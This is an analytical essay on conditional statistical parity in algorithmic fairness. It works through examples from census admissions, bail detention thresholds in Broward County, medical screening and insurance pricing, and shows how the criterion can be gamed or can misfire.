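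The 2011 paper opens with the Adult data, a set of American census records in which women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and earned $10,900 a year, while men worked 42.4 hours and earned $30,400. At the men's average pay per hour, women would have earned about $26,100, so hours explain only about $4,300 of the $19,500 gap. Giving both sexes the same income, say $20,000, would pay men less per hour, as Žliobaitė and colleagues point out, but the actual incomes were much further from equal pay per hour.

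A difference in overall rates can also suggest discrimination where a comparison within strata finds none. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives an example with ten invented job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, which the paper reports as discrimination of 40%. The example also lists the type of job each person applied for. All four applicants for board positions succeeded, three men and one woman. In healthcare, the only woman succeeded, as did one of the two men. The other three women applied for jobs in education, and all of them failed. No man applied for those jobs, so we can't tell whether a man would have done better. Conditioning on job type therefore removes the evidence of discrimination against women, but it doesn't establish that there was none.

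### Two conditions for a fair classifier

Žliobaitė and colleagues require a model trained on biased records to give both groups the same rate of favourable decisions within each stratum, and they require that rate to be the correct one, r\*(e). Most later writers quote a formula for conditional statistical parity that includes only the requirement of equal rates.

Requiring only equal admission rates within each programme still allows redlining. An admissions committee that cannot see applicants' sex but wants fewer women could cut the admission rate to 5% in medicine and raise it to 55% in computer science. Men and women in the same programme would have the same chance, but the university would admit 15% of women and 45% of men. This 30-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap that open bias produced. The committee would be discriminating by programme instead of sex, which would harm the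 200 men who applied for medicine as well as the women.

A model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. In one simulation, Žliobaitė and colleagues set the same admission threshold, a score of 70, for medicine and computer science, but added five points to men's scores and subtracted five from women's. They then trained a decision tree, a model that classifies people through a series of simple questions, on programme and score but not sex. The tree reproduced the bias through applicants' choice of programme, and the effect was stronger when men's and women's preferences differed more. In the training data, men who scored between 66 and 75 were admitted, while women with the same scores were refused. A model that isn't given applicants' sex makes the fewest mistakes in this range by refusing those who applied to medicine, most of whom are women, and admitting those who applied to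 computer science, most of whom are men.

Fixing the rate for each stratum prevents this if the reference rates come from the historical records. If an auditor calculates them from the new decisions, the committee passes, because its midpoints are 5% for medicine and 55% for computer science, and the formula then counts all 30 points as explained. With reference rates of 20% and 40%, only 12 points are explained and 18 are not.

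The method also relies on the paper's stated assumption that the historical records are free of redlining. If the committee had been setting rates of 5% and 55% for years, the method would treat those rates in the records as correct, and a model that met both conditions would continue the policy. The method can prevent a new model from turning bias against women into bias against medicine, but it can't detect whether people had already done so. This limitation is considerable because lenders and employers with a reason to hide discrimination are the most likely to have used a proxy.

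### Local massaging

To meet both conditions, Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the historical decisions before training a model on them. They adapt massaging, the relabelling method with which Kamiran and Calders equalise overall rates. The adapted version is "local" because it works separately within each stratum:

1. Divide the records into strata, here the two programmes.
2. In each stratum, train a ranker, a model that estimates every applicant's probability of admission.
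3. Calculate the midpoint between the men's and women's admission rates.
4. Multiply the number of men in the stratum by the distance between their rate and the midpoint. Change that many admitted men to refused, starting with those whom the ranker places closest to the borderline.
5. Do the same for women in the other direction, changing refusals to admissions.
6. Train an ordinary classifier on the corrected records.

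At the biased university, the changes are as follows:

| Change to the records | Medicine | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Men, from admitted to refused | 10 | 40 |
| Women, from refused to admitted | 40 | 10 |

The corrected records match those of the unbiased university, with 24% of women and 36% of men admitted. Removing the whole gap while keeping 600 admissions would have taken 110 changes in each direction instead of 50.

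The method starts with people close to the threshold because a small bias changes the result only for them. In the simulated medicine programme, bias kept out the women who scored between 81 and 85. They are the highest-scoring women among those refused, so a ranker that orders applicants by score will correct the right records. As with the older relabelling method, a poor ranking leads to the wrong corrections, and the ranker here is trained on the same biased records that the method is meant to repair.

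The paper also proposes local preferential sampling, which leaves the decisions unchanged but deletes some borderline records and duplicates others to make the rates match. As printed, the algorithm deletes and duplicates only half as many records as it should. For women in medicine, it would delete 20 refusals and duplicate 20 admissions, raising their admission rate from 15% to 17.5% instead of the intended 20%.

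### The experiments on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods on 15,696 records from the Adult data and on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, where the model predicts whether someone has a high-income occupation. Sex was the protected attribute in both. They treated each other attribute in turn as the explanation and measured the unexplained difference in a decision tree's predictions for records it had not been trained on.

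Race explained none of the income gap between American men and women, because the proportion of women is about the same in every race. Age and working hours explained part of it. In the Dutch data, most attributes explained little, although education, age and economic activity explained some of the gap.

Removing sex from the training data left an unexplained difference, especially in the Adult data. The older methods equalised overall rates as designed, and massaging brought the gap in the Adult data to zero. But this created an unexplained difference in favour of women when age or working hours counted as an explanation, and a larger one when marital status did. In the Dutch data, the older methods overcorrected when education was the explanation.

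On the Adult data, the local methods reduced the unexplained difference to nearly zero for almost every attribute, but on the Dutch data some of it remained. The paper's explanation is that the methods were designed for cases where another attribute is strongly correlated with sex, which was not true of the Dutch data. According to the abstract, the methods remove "exactly the bad discrimination", but the Dutch results do not support this. In the journal version, Kamiran and colleagues write "almost exclusively" instead.

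The local methods reduced accuracy by at most 5%. This probably overstates the loss, because the test compares predictions with the original records. If those records contain discrimination, a model that corrects it will score as less accurate.

These results are good evidence that a classifier trained on corrected records will carry the correction over to new people, but much weaker evidence that the correction was the right one. The experiments measure success with the same formula that determined how many records to change, and nobody knows how much discrimination the census data contain. The Adult records list people's incomes, not the decisions of an employer who might have favoured men, so an unexplained difference in them could reflect discrimination or something the census didn't record.

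Using several explanations at once might reduce that uncertainty, but if salaries may depend on both hours and experience, for example, each combination of the two needs its own stratum. With enough attributes, every person is alone in a stratum, with no one to compare them with, so the measured discrimination disappears. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to sort the Adult records into between 5 and 16 groups of broadly similar people, leaving out sex, income and the attributes most closely tied to sex. The older methods again overshot, while the local ones removed nearly all of the unexplained difference. But if the men in a cluster work somewhat longer hours than the women, the method will count the effect of those hours as discrimination. Using more clusters to avoid this leaves fewer people in each to compare.

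## Conditional statistical parity as Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it

In their 2017 paper on bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote the requirement of equal rates within each stratum as one equation, in which d(x) is the chance that a court detains a defendant with record x until trial:

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

The function ℓ picks the legitimate attributes out of a record. The equation means that, among defendants with the same legitimate attributes, each group's average chance of detention equals the average for all of them. If the number of prior convictions is the only legitimate attribute, the court must detain Black defendants with two convictions at the same rate as white defendants with two convictions, and likewise for every other number.

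Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, write the same condition as a statement of independence, meaning that once we know a person's "admissible" attributes, knowing their group doesn't help predict the decision. They measure departures from it by averaging the absolute gap between groups in each stratum over the strata. Gaps in opposite directions therefore can't cancel, though they can in the unexplained difference of Žliobaitė and colleagues.

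### From parity to no constraint at all

If ℓ picks out nothing, everyone is in one stratum and the equation becomes ordinary statistical parity. If ℓ keeps the whole record, everyone in a stratum has an identical record, including the same race. No stratum then has two groups to compare, so a court could detain every Black defendant and release every white one without violating the equation.

Suppose instead that ℓ keeps everything except race. The equation then requires blindness, meaning that any two defendants who differ only in race must have the same chance of detention. In a footnote, Corbett-Davies and colleagues call conditional parity "closely related" to blindness and suggest that it eases two of blindness's limitations, namely that other attributes correlate with race and that hiding race need not reduce disparities. Conditional parity does this by restricting how attributes that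 are not on the list can affect decisions. If only convictions are legitimate, a court can't let postcodes create a racial gap in detention rates among people with the same number of convictions. But this advantage depends on a short list and disappears once the list includes everything but race.

Conditional parity doesn't guarantee overall parity. The unbiased university of Žliobaitė and colleagues, for example, treated men and women alike in each programme but admitted a larger share of the men overall. A court that satisfies conditional parity has equal overall detention rates if the legitimate attributes have the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise the rates are equal only if the court detains people at the same rate in every stratum, or if the differences between strata happen to offset one another.

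### Who defined it first

Corbett-Davies and colleagues present conditional statistical parity as one of three "popular definitions" from past work, along with statistical parity and equal false positive rates. For conditional parity they cite Dwork and colleagues (2012) and the 2013 journal article by Kamiran and colleagues, whose local massaging they describe as a way to achieve it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' definition draws clearly on Kamiran and colleagues and more loosely on Dwork and colleagues. Under Dwork and colleagues' approach, a similarity metric that puts everyone with the same legitimate attributes at distance zero would guarantee conditional parity. It would also require much more, because every individual in a stratum would need the same chance of a given decision, while conditional parity requires only that each group in the stratum have the same average chance.

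Later papers often leave these predecessors out. Bian and You, for example, credit the definition to the 2017 paper alone. Differences in vocabulary probably contribute to this, since someone who searches for "conditional statistical parity" will not easily find work on "explainable discrimination". Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

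A reader who starts from the 2017 paper finds the definition presented with an estimate of what is lost by satisfying it, and only a footnote in its favour. The Berkeley example, the argument about reverse discrimination and the requirement that the common rate be correct are all in the earlier work.

### One threshold, two or eight

What Corbett-Davies and colleagues added was an account of the best rule under each definition. They suppose that a court wants to prevent violent crime without detaining people needlessly. Y is 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and 0 otherwise. The "immediate utility" of a rule is

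u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)]

The first term stands for crimes prevented. The second stands for people detained, each at a cost of c, measured in crimes. If c is 0.25, detaining four people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. The court doesn't know Y, but it can estimate the risk p, the probability that Y is 1 given the defendant's record. The utility is then

u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)]

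Detaining a defendant with risk p contributes p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c and releases everyone else. This is the first part of Corbett-Davies and colleagues' Theorem 3.2. The court applies a single threshold to defendants of every race.

Under statistical parity, the court must detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each group until it reaches the required share. If the groups have different distributions of risk, the cut-off falls at a different level of risk in each, so the best rule has one threshold per group. Conditional parity applies the same requirement within every stratum, so the best rule has a threshold for each combination of group and stratum. With two races and four bands of prior convictions, there are eight thresholds.

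The same reasoning determines the size of the quota. Raising the quota slightly adds the people at each group's threshold, so the court should stop raising it when their average risk, weighted by group size, has fallen to c. With two groups, one threshold will usually be above c and the other below it. Local massaging generally does not reach this optimum because, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe it, it leaves each stratum's overall rate unchanged.

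Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to one threshold per group, though the argument is less obvious. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing riskier ones. The court releases ten detainees with a 10% risk, nine of whom would not reoffend. It can then detain 18 people with a 50% risk, nine of whom would not reoffend, without changing the false positive rate. This exchange allows one additional crime but prevents nine others. Such an exchange is possible under any rule that doesn't use thresholds, so the best rule must use them.

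The theorem assumes that risk varies smoothly, without clumps of people at exactly the same level. It also assumes that every violent crime is equally bad and every detention equally costly, although the paper notes that relaxing these two assumptions would not change the results much.

### Equal risk, unequal treatment

An example with 200 hypothetical defendants, 100 from each group, shows how these thresholds affect individuals. All of them have one or two prior convictions, and their risk depends only on age. Prior convictions are a legitimate factor but age is not, and c is 0.25.

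| Age | Risk | Group A | Group B | Detained, single threshold (A / B) | Detained, conditional parity (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 |
| 25 to 40 | 30% | 40 | 30 | 40 / 30 | 20 / 30 |
| Over 40 | 10% | 40 | 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

The best rule under conditional parity detains 40 people from each group. To do this, the court releases half of the 25-to-40-year-olds in group A, perhaps by lottery, and detains everyone of that age in group B. Two 30-year-olds with the same convictions and the same risk can therefore receive different decisions because of their race.

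This complaint differs from that of Dwork and colleagues. In their examples, someone selects the wrong members of a group out of malice, ignorance or indifference. Here the court carefully selects the riskiest people in both groups, and the constraint itself causes the unequal treatment. Conditional parity can also treat people of the same race unequally, because its thresholds vary between strata. A white defendant with no convictions and a white defendant with three might have the same risk and still receive different decisions.

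A court could satisfy conditional parity without considering race by looking only at convictions, but it would have to ignore everything else it knows. In the example, the average risk of the 200 defendants is 23%, which is below 25%, so the court would release them all. They would commit 46 violent crimes, compared with 16 under the rule in the table and 10 under a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' conclusion that to satisfy common measures of fairness "one must set multiple, race-specific thresholds" is therefore too strong for conditional parity. The theorem shows that using race achieves conditional parity with the smallest loss, not that it is the only way to achieve it.

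In the United States, it may be illegal to satisfy conditional statistical parity in the way that gives up the least public safety, which is to set race-specific thresholds for detention. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review, when government classifies people by race, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected such thresholds to trigger it. They counted this in favour of a single threshold, which avoids the classification and also maximises public safety. They cited a 2016 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a race-conscious admissions programme. The Court has since become stricter. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that in 2023 it barred universities from explicitly considering race in admissions.

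In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, which predates that ruling, Kim argues that not every race-conscious effort to reduce bias triggers heightened scrutiny, and that courts should first ask whether a particular use of race is discrimination at all. This argument seems to help an auditor who uses race to compare detention rates within strata more than it helps a court that applies different thresholds by race, since only the court makes some people's freedom depend on their race.

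### The cost in Broward County

To find out how much each definition would reduce public safety, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. They kept Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored within 30 days of arrest, and left out ordinary traffic offences. They also kept only people who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. This left 3,377 people.

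Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model to predict a violent re-arrest within two years, using every available feature except race. It gave a random reoffender a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS classed as medium or high risk. For conditional parity, the only legitimate attribute was the number of prior convictions, in four bands: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. The researchers split the data at random 100 times, each time using 70% to train the model and set the thresholds and the remaining 30% to measure the results. These are the averages:

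| Rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" means the single-threshold rule would have released the person. The rise in violent crime covers crimes by released defendants and is also measured against the single-threshold rule. A test group had about 1,013 people, and each rule detained about 304 of them. Statistical parity therefore jailed about 52 low-risk people in place of the same number of riskier ones, and conditional statistical parity jailed about 30.

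The single threshold had its own drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later re-arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These rates help to explain the 17%. They imply that about 55% of the sample was Black. To detain 30% of each group, the court has to release a quarter of the Black defendants it would have detained and detain white defendants in their place. These replacements make up about 18% of all detainees, close to the reported figure, so nearly all of the low-risk detainees under parity must be white. The additional violence would probably fall mainly on Black communities, though they would also have fewer of their members in jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an early version of the later article, note that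 most violent offenders know their victims and that most violent crime is between people of the same race.

Conditional parity appears to have smaller drawbacks in the table, but it also does less to close the racial gap in detention. The paper doesn't give each race's detention rate under conditional parity, but the other figures limit how far the gap could narrow. In the most favourable case, every exchange would replace a Black detainee with a white one. Black defendants' rate would then fall to about 34% and white defendants' would rise to about 25%, leaving a gap of roughly ten points, nearly half of the original 22.

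The 4% figure also depends on which attributes count as legitimate, a choice that Corbett-Davies and colleagues say "significantly impacts results". If every feature except race had counted, the figure would have been zero, because their model ignores race and a single threshold would already treat people with the same features alike. But adding an attribute can also raise the figure. If young Black defendants are detained more often than young white defendants, and older white defendants more often than older Black defendants, the two gaps may cancel out overall. Once age counts as legitimate, the court has to correct both.

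### How far the figures can be trusted

The study measures crime by arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make Black defendants look riskier than they are. They think the problem is smaller for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested is consistent with victims' reports.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, is more critical of the 2017 study, which he cites as one of many that assert a trade-off. He argues that a model can be accurate about a biased measure and inaccurate about what matters. If so, a fairness constraint may bring decisions closer to the truth while appearing to make them less accurate. He is right that the 9% is a rise in recorded re-arrests and not in crime, but the true rise in crime could be larger or smaller. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of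 Fairness* cites evidence that police are somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault. If that was also true in Broward County, the study would have understated the rise in crime that parity would cause.

Cofone also argues that there can be no trade-off when a definition of fairness refers to accuracy, as equalized odds does. The Broward results count against this. Equal false positive rates are a requirement about errors, but a court can meet that requirement by making more mistakes about one group, and in Broward it came with an estimated 7% more violent crime.

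Immediate utility leaves out the later effects of a decision. This omission matters little when predicting who will commit a violent crime before trial, but it is serious in lending or hiring, where current decisions affect who will qualify later. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018) models a firm whose decisions affect people's incentives, and finds that without a fairness constraint, those decisions can discourage members of the disfavoured group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest that lending preferentially to minorities might lead to a more productive distribution of wealth in the long run.

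The theorem's support for a single threshold also depends on the assumption that detaining any defendant does the same harm. Without that assumption, group-specific thresholds may be optimal even with no fairness constraint. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm than detaining white ones. If c were 0.3 for one group and 0.25 for the other, the court would maximise utility by using those two thresholds.

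The table's figures are also for exact equality, which few people demand. The first steps towards parity add little violent crime, because they exchange people just above the threshold for people just below it. Later exchanges add more, because they involve people further apart in risk. If similar numbers of people lie at each level of risk near the threshold, closing half of the gap adds only about a quarter as much violent crime as closing all of it, or roughly 2% instead of 9%.

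The single threshold releases 60% of Black defendants and 82% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.73, which is below the 0.8 used in employment law's four-fifths rule. Raising the ratio to 0.8 would close less than a third of the gap and, on the same rough estimate, increase violent crime by less than 1%. But 0.8 isn't necessarily the right target. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the "rule" is not a legal standard for establishing discrimination and call it a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses some suspicious ones.

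The results come from a few thousand people in one county, and the paper averages them over the 100 splits without reporting how much they varied. The sample excludes people who spent much of the two years in custody for other reasons, and two years is much longer than most defendants wait for trial. The finding that parity causes some loss when risk distributions differ rests on the theorem and will hold elsewhere under its assumptions, but the 9%, 7% and 4% figures may not.

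### The group's later work

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel turned the single threshold into a general recommendation to "treat similarly risky people similarly". This resembles individual fairness with risk as the similarity metric, except that a threshold of 25%, for example, still leads to opposite decisions for defendants with risks of 24% and 26%. They list exceptions to the recommendation, such as universities that want a diverse student body.

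A single threshold can also be unfair if the risk scores are unfair. The 2017 paper describes a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. Each score is accurate on average, and everyone faces the same threshold, yet he detains only Black defendants. Checking for conditional parity would expose him, because Black and white defendants with the same number of arrests would have very different detention rates. This is a good reason to check for conditional parity even if one rejects it as a constraint.

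The longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues published in 2023, uses medical examples such as diabetes screening to separate the harm of parity from disputes about crime and punishment. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in a national survey have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. They could screen 75% of each group by using thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, but some Asian patients would then miss a test they need and some white patients would get one they don't need. There are enough tests for everyone, so neither group gains from the other's loss.

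The 2023 article doesn't discuss conditional statistical parity, but the diabetes example is an awkward case for it. The risk model uses only age, body mass index and race. If age and body mass index are the legitimate attributes, conditional parity requires doctors to treat patients who share them alike, regardless of race. But Asian patients have a higher risk than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A race-blind threshold of 1.5% in effect screens white patients at a risk of about 1% and Asian patients only at about 3%. These effective thresholds are further apart than those under ordinary parity. Conditioning on age and body mass index widens the gap here because race helps predict risk even after accounting for them.

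Parity does better when decision-makers have more than one aim. The 2023 article considers a college that wants both a well-prepared class and a diverse one. Several stricter fairness definitions almost always force such a college to accept less of both than it could have had, but statistical parity need not. An efficient college uses one threshold per group, so with two groups it can choose the two thresholds to fill the available places and equalise the admission rates.

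The same count suggests that conditional parity will usually fail this test. With four strata, the college must meet four parity requirements and fill a set number of places, and two thresholds can't normally satisfy all five. It would have to vary its thresholds between strata, rejecting some applicants in favour of less prepared members of their own group. Admitting the better-prepared applicants instead could improve the class without making it less diverse.

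The other medical example is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, with about 1,000 places for nearly 50,000 patients. If the hospital enrols the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 205 of those enrolled are Black and 758 turn out to have high costs. Under parity, these numbers fall to 113 and 747. Black patients in the data are more likely to have high costs, so enrolling racial groups at equal rates gives them fewer places. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern reverses, and parity gives Black patients more places.

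Medical cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients with the same predicted costs as white patients are considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. The 2023 article endorses an earlier proposal to predict patients' health instead of their costs. That change addresses the reason a sick patient is predicted to cost little, which neither a single threshold on predicted cost nor equal enrolment rates would do.

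## Whether conditioning answers the individual-level objections

Conditional parity divides each group into strata and requires ordinary parity within each stratum, so the objection of Dwork and colleagues can still apply there. Its strength depends on how much the people in a stratum have in common.

### The wrong people from the right stratum

The firm in the interview example invites 20 of the 100 applicants in each group, all of them qualified in group A and none in group B. Suppose that 50 applicants in each group hold a degree, 25 of them qualified, and that a degree is the only legitimate attribute. The firm interviews only degree-holders.

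| Interviewed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-holders | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Applicants without a degree | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Qualified degree-holders | 20 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The rates are equal in both strata, so conditional parity holds exactly, but everyone from group B still fails the interview. The ploy still works because group B has 25 unqualified people with degrees, enough to fill the 20 places.

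A more informative attribute would restrict the firm. If each group had only 30 degree-holders, 25 of them qualified, group B would have five unqualified degree-holders. At least 15 of the 20 the firm interviewed from that group would be qualified. In general, a firm that selects m people from a stratum with u unqualified members must include at least m − u qualified ones. Conditional parity therefore protects qualified people only to the extent that the legitimate attributes distinguish them from unqualified people.

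The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that conditional parity "gives a decision maker a tool to game the system" and bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy. It recommends asking domain experts or legal officers which attributes may justify a difference. It doesn't explain how the gaming would work, but a firm that chooses the legitimate attribute itself can interview fewer people from group B. Suppose it chooses a degree, which only 25 of the group's 50 people have. At a rate of 40%, it interviews ten of them, whereas ordinary parity would have required 20 interviews. Experts could stop the firm from choosing a convenient attribute, but it could still choose badly among the people who have it.

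The survey's hiring example, with twelve invented applicants, comes close to illustrating this. In one stratum, two women and two men have the same education and two years' experience. The model selects both men and one woman, so the stratum fails parity. The woman it selects is the one the employer had rejected, and it turns down the one the employer had hired. If the model also turned down the man the employer had rejected, both selection rates would be 50% and the stratum would pass, but the model would still have selected the wrong woman.

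### A field of study that misleads

In the reduced-utility example, the firm invites every economist and nobody else. It gets 20 qualified people from group A but 20 unqualified ones from group B, whose qualified applicants all studied engineering.

Field of study seems a legitimate attribute for a job. If we condition on it, the firm satisfies conditional parity, because it invites 100% of economists and 0% of everyone else in both groups. Any rule that uses only the legitimate attributes satisfies conditional parity, even if the firm has badly misjudged what those attributes show about applicants.

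Conditional parity also rules out a fair correction that ordinary parity allows. Suppose the firm discovers its mistake and invites 20 of the qualified engineers in group B, along with the 20 qualified economists in group A. Everyone it interviews is now qualified, and it interviews 20% of each group, which satisfies ordinary parity. But it invites all of the economists in group A and none in group B, which violates conditional parity.

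The firm could avoid this by conditioning on something that means the same in both groups, such as a work sample. But it would know to do so only after discovering that field of study means different things in the two groups.

### Subsets with no counterpart

Conditional statistical parity prevents subset targeting only when the legitimate attributes define the targeted subset. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each group are interested in an ad, and the advertiser shows it to 200 people in each group, choosing interested people in the protected group and uninterested people in the other. This satisfies statistical parity. If interest counts as a legitimate attribute, it violates conditional parity, because the ad reaches 67% of the interested people in the protected group and none in the other. If age is the only legitimate attribute, the advertiser can satisfy conditional parity by matching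 the rates in every age band while still choosing people by interest.

Conditional parity may protect individuals from targeting less than ordinary parity does. Under ordinary parity, an advertiser that wants to single out the 50 people with AIDS in a population of 100,000 must also select 4,950 HIV-negative people, so that HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are selected at the same rate. If AIDS counts as a legitimate attribute, the advertiser can target exactly those 50 people and still satisfy conditional parity. Everyone with AIDS is HIV-positive, so that stratum has no second group to compare. Among people without AIDS, the advertiser selects no one, so the rate is zero for both groups.

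### Strata as a similarity metric

Individual fairness leads to conditional parity if the similarity metric d treats everyone in a stratum as identical. If x and y have the same legitimate attributes, the Lipschitz condition on their chances of an interview becomes

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) = 0

Everyone in the stratum therefore has the same chance, so the two groups' averages are equal too.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because people can have unequal chances even when the group averages are equal. Among degree-holders, the 40% rate in group A averages 80% for qualified people and 0% for unqualified people, while in group B those two rates are reversed.

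Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) write in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* that both criteria express the idea of treating similar individuals similarly, with the strata determining who is similar. This overstates what conditional parity does for individuals, because conditional parity compares only groups of similar people.

Replacing conditional parity with its individual counterpart would not be a good solution either. The firm could fill its 20 interviews per group from the degree-holders in three ways:

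| Selection | Chance for a qualified degree-holder (A / B) | Conditional parity | Individual fairness if all degree-holders count as identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ploy | 80% / 0% | Satisfied | Violated |
| Lottery | 40% / 40% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Merit in both groups | 80% / 80% | Satisfied | Violated |

Conditional parity allows merit, the lottery and the ploy. The individual version allows only the lottery, which gives about half of the interviews to unqualified people. The fault lies in the metric, which treats qualified and unqualified degree-holders as alike when they are not. If the metric puts them at distance 1 and equally qualified people at distance 0, the individual version allows merit and the lottery but forbids the ploy.

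Individual fairness under this better metric still guarantees conditional parity in the example, because half of the degree-holders in each group are qualified. The Earthmover distance between the two groups of degree-holders is therefore zero, and the theorem of Dwork and colleagues implies that no individually fair rule can create a gap between them. If only 15 of group B's 50 degree-holders were qualified, the distance would be 0.2, and a firm could be fair to every individual and still violate conditional parity by 20 percentage points. So the two criteria can conflict when the strata leave out something relevant that differs between the groups.

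### Conditioning on qualification itself

The natural response is to make the strata finer, until everyone in a stratum really is alike. The most direct way is to condition on the outcome Y, here whether the applicant is qualified:

E[M(X) | Y, g(X)] = E[M(X) | Y]

Equalized odds is parity conditional on the true outcome. Ritov and colleagues treat conditional parity as a general form that covers many criteria, including statistical parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

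The interview ploy fails statistical parity conditioned on qualification, since the firm interviews 67% of qualified applicants in group A and none in group B. The firm that selects economists also fails, with the same rates. Being qualified, unlike having a degree in economics, must mean the same thing in both groups.

Conditioning on qualification is difficult because the firm must find out who is qualified. Its interview records show no qualified people in group B, so the qualified stratum has no one from group B to compare.

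The label may also be biased. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues argue that this doesn't establish discrimination, because cannabis use might differ between the groups, and that one should compare users. This is sound in principle, but nobody has a list of users. Suppose that 200 people in each of two groups use cannabis, that police discover 100 of them in one group and 50 in the other, and that they charge 80% of those they discover. If police records serve as the label for cannabis use, the charge rate is 80% in both groups, even though police charge 40% of actual users in the first group and 20% in the second.

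Equalized odds can leave a wide gap between groups even with a perfect label. In an example from *Machine learning fairness notions*, 16 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women are qualified, and an employer makes offers to eight men and one woman. According to the survey, the gap may persist into the next generation, since a well-paid job helps parents educate their children, and it is controversial whether this counts against equalized odds. The result is at least fair to qualified individuals, because half of the qualified people of each sex get an offer.

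### Too few people to compare

A firm that can't observe qualification might approximate it by conditioning on more of each applicant's record, such as grades, experience and references, but the strata soon become too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 strata, but the firm has only 200 applicants. Education and experience alone divide the survey's twelve invented applicants into seven strata, only three of which contain both sexes.

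Small strata can also make a fair rule look unfair. Suppose a stratum has five people from each group and the firm gives each of them a 40% chance by separate lotteries. The two groups' rates will be equal only a quarter of the time, and the average gap, ignoring its direction, will be 24 percentage points. With 50 people from each group, the average gap is still about 8 points. Averaging absolute gaps over strata, as Vologdin and colleagues do, keeps these random differences from cancelling out. An auditor needs a statistical test to tell whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

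Ritov and colleagues use a kernel test, which handles continuous legitimate attributes, such as risk, without dividing them into bands. Roughly, the test removes whatever the legitimate attributes predict from both the decision and the protected attribute, then checks whether the remainders are related. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two records are. It lets the test use data from people with nearly the same attributes when few or none have exactly the same ones.

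They applied the test to 98,441 car insurance quotes obtained by ProPublica. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with no accidents, at addresses in different postcodes. The legitimate attribute was risk, measured by how much insurers paid out per insured car in each postcode. For seven of nine large insurers in California, quotes were related to the minority share of the population even after accounting for risk, with p-values below 0.001. For the other two, the test found no evidence of such a relationship.

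One of the seven, Progressive, passed a cruder test that compared 145 "underserved" postcodes with the rest. Splitting a continuous protected attribute into two groups can hide differences within each group.

These results don't measure the size of the differences. For one insurer, Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers paid $1.54 less than risk predicted and other customers $1.65 more, on the admittedly unrealistic assumption that it insured the same number of cars in every postcode. The risk figures also cover all drivers in a postcode, who may differ from the teacher.

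Their proposed correction illustrates how little conditional parity guarantees individuals. They would shift costs between postcodes and add a random amount to premiums, for example by making the price depend slightly on barely relevant information. In their calculation, this equalised the average and spread of the two groups' premiums after accounting for risk. But two equally risky neighbours could then pay different prices for no good reason.

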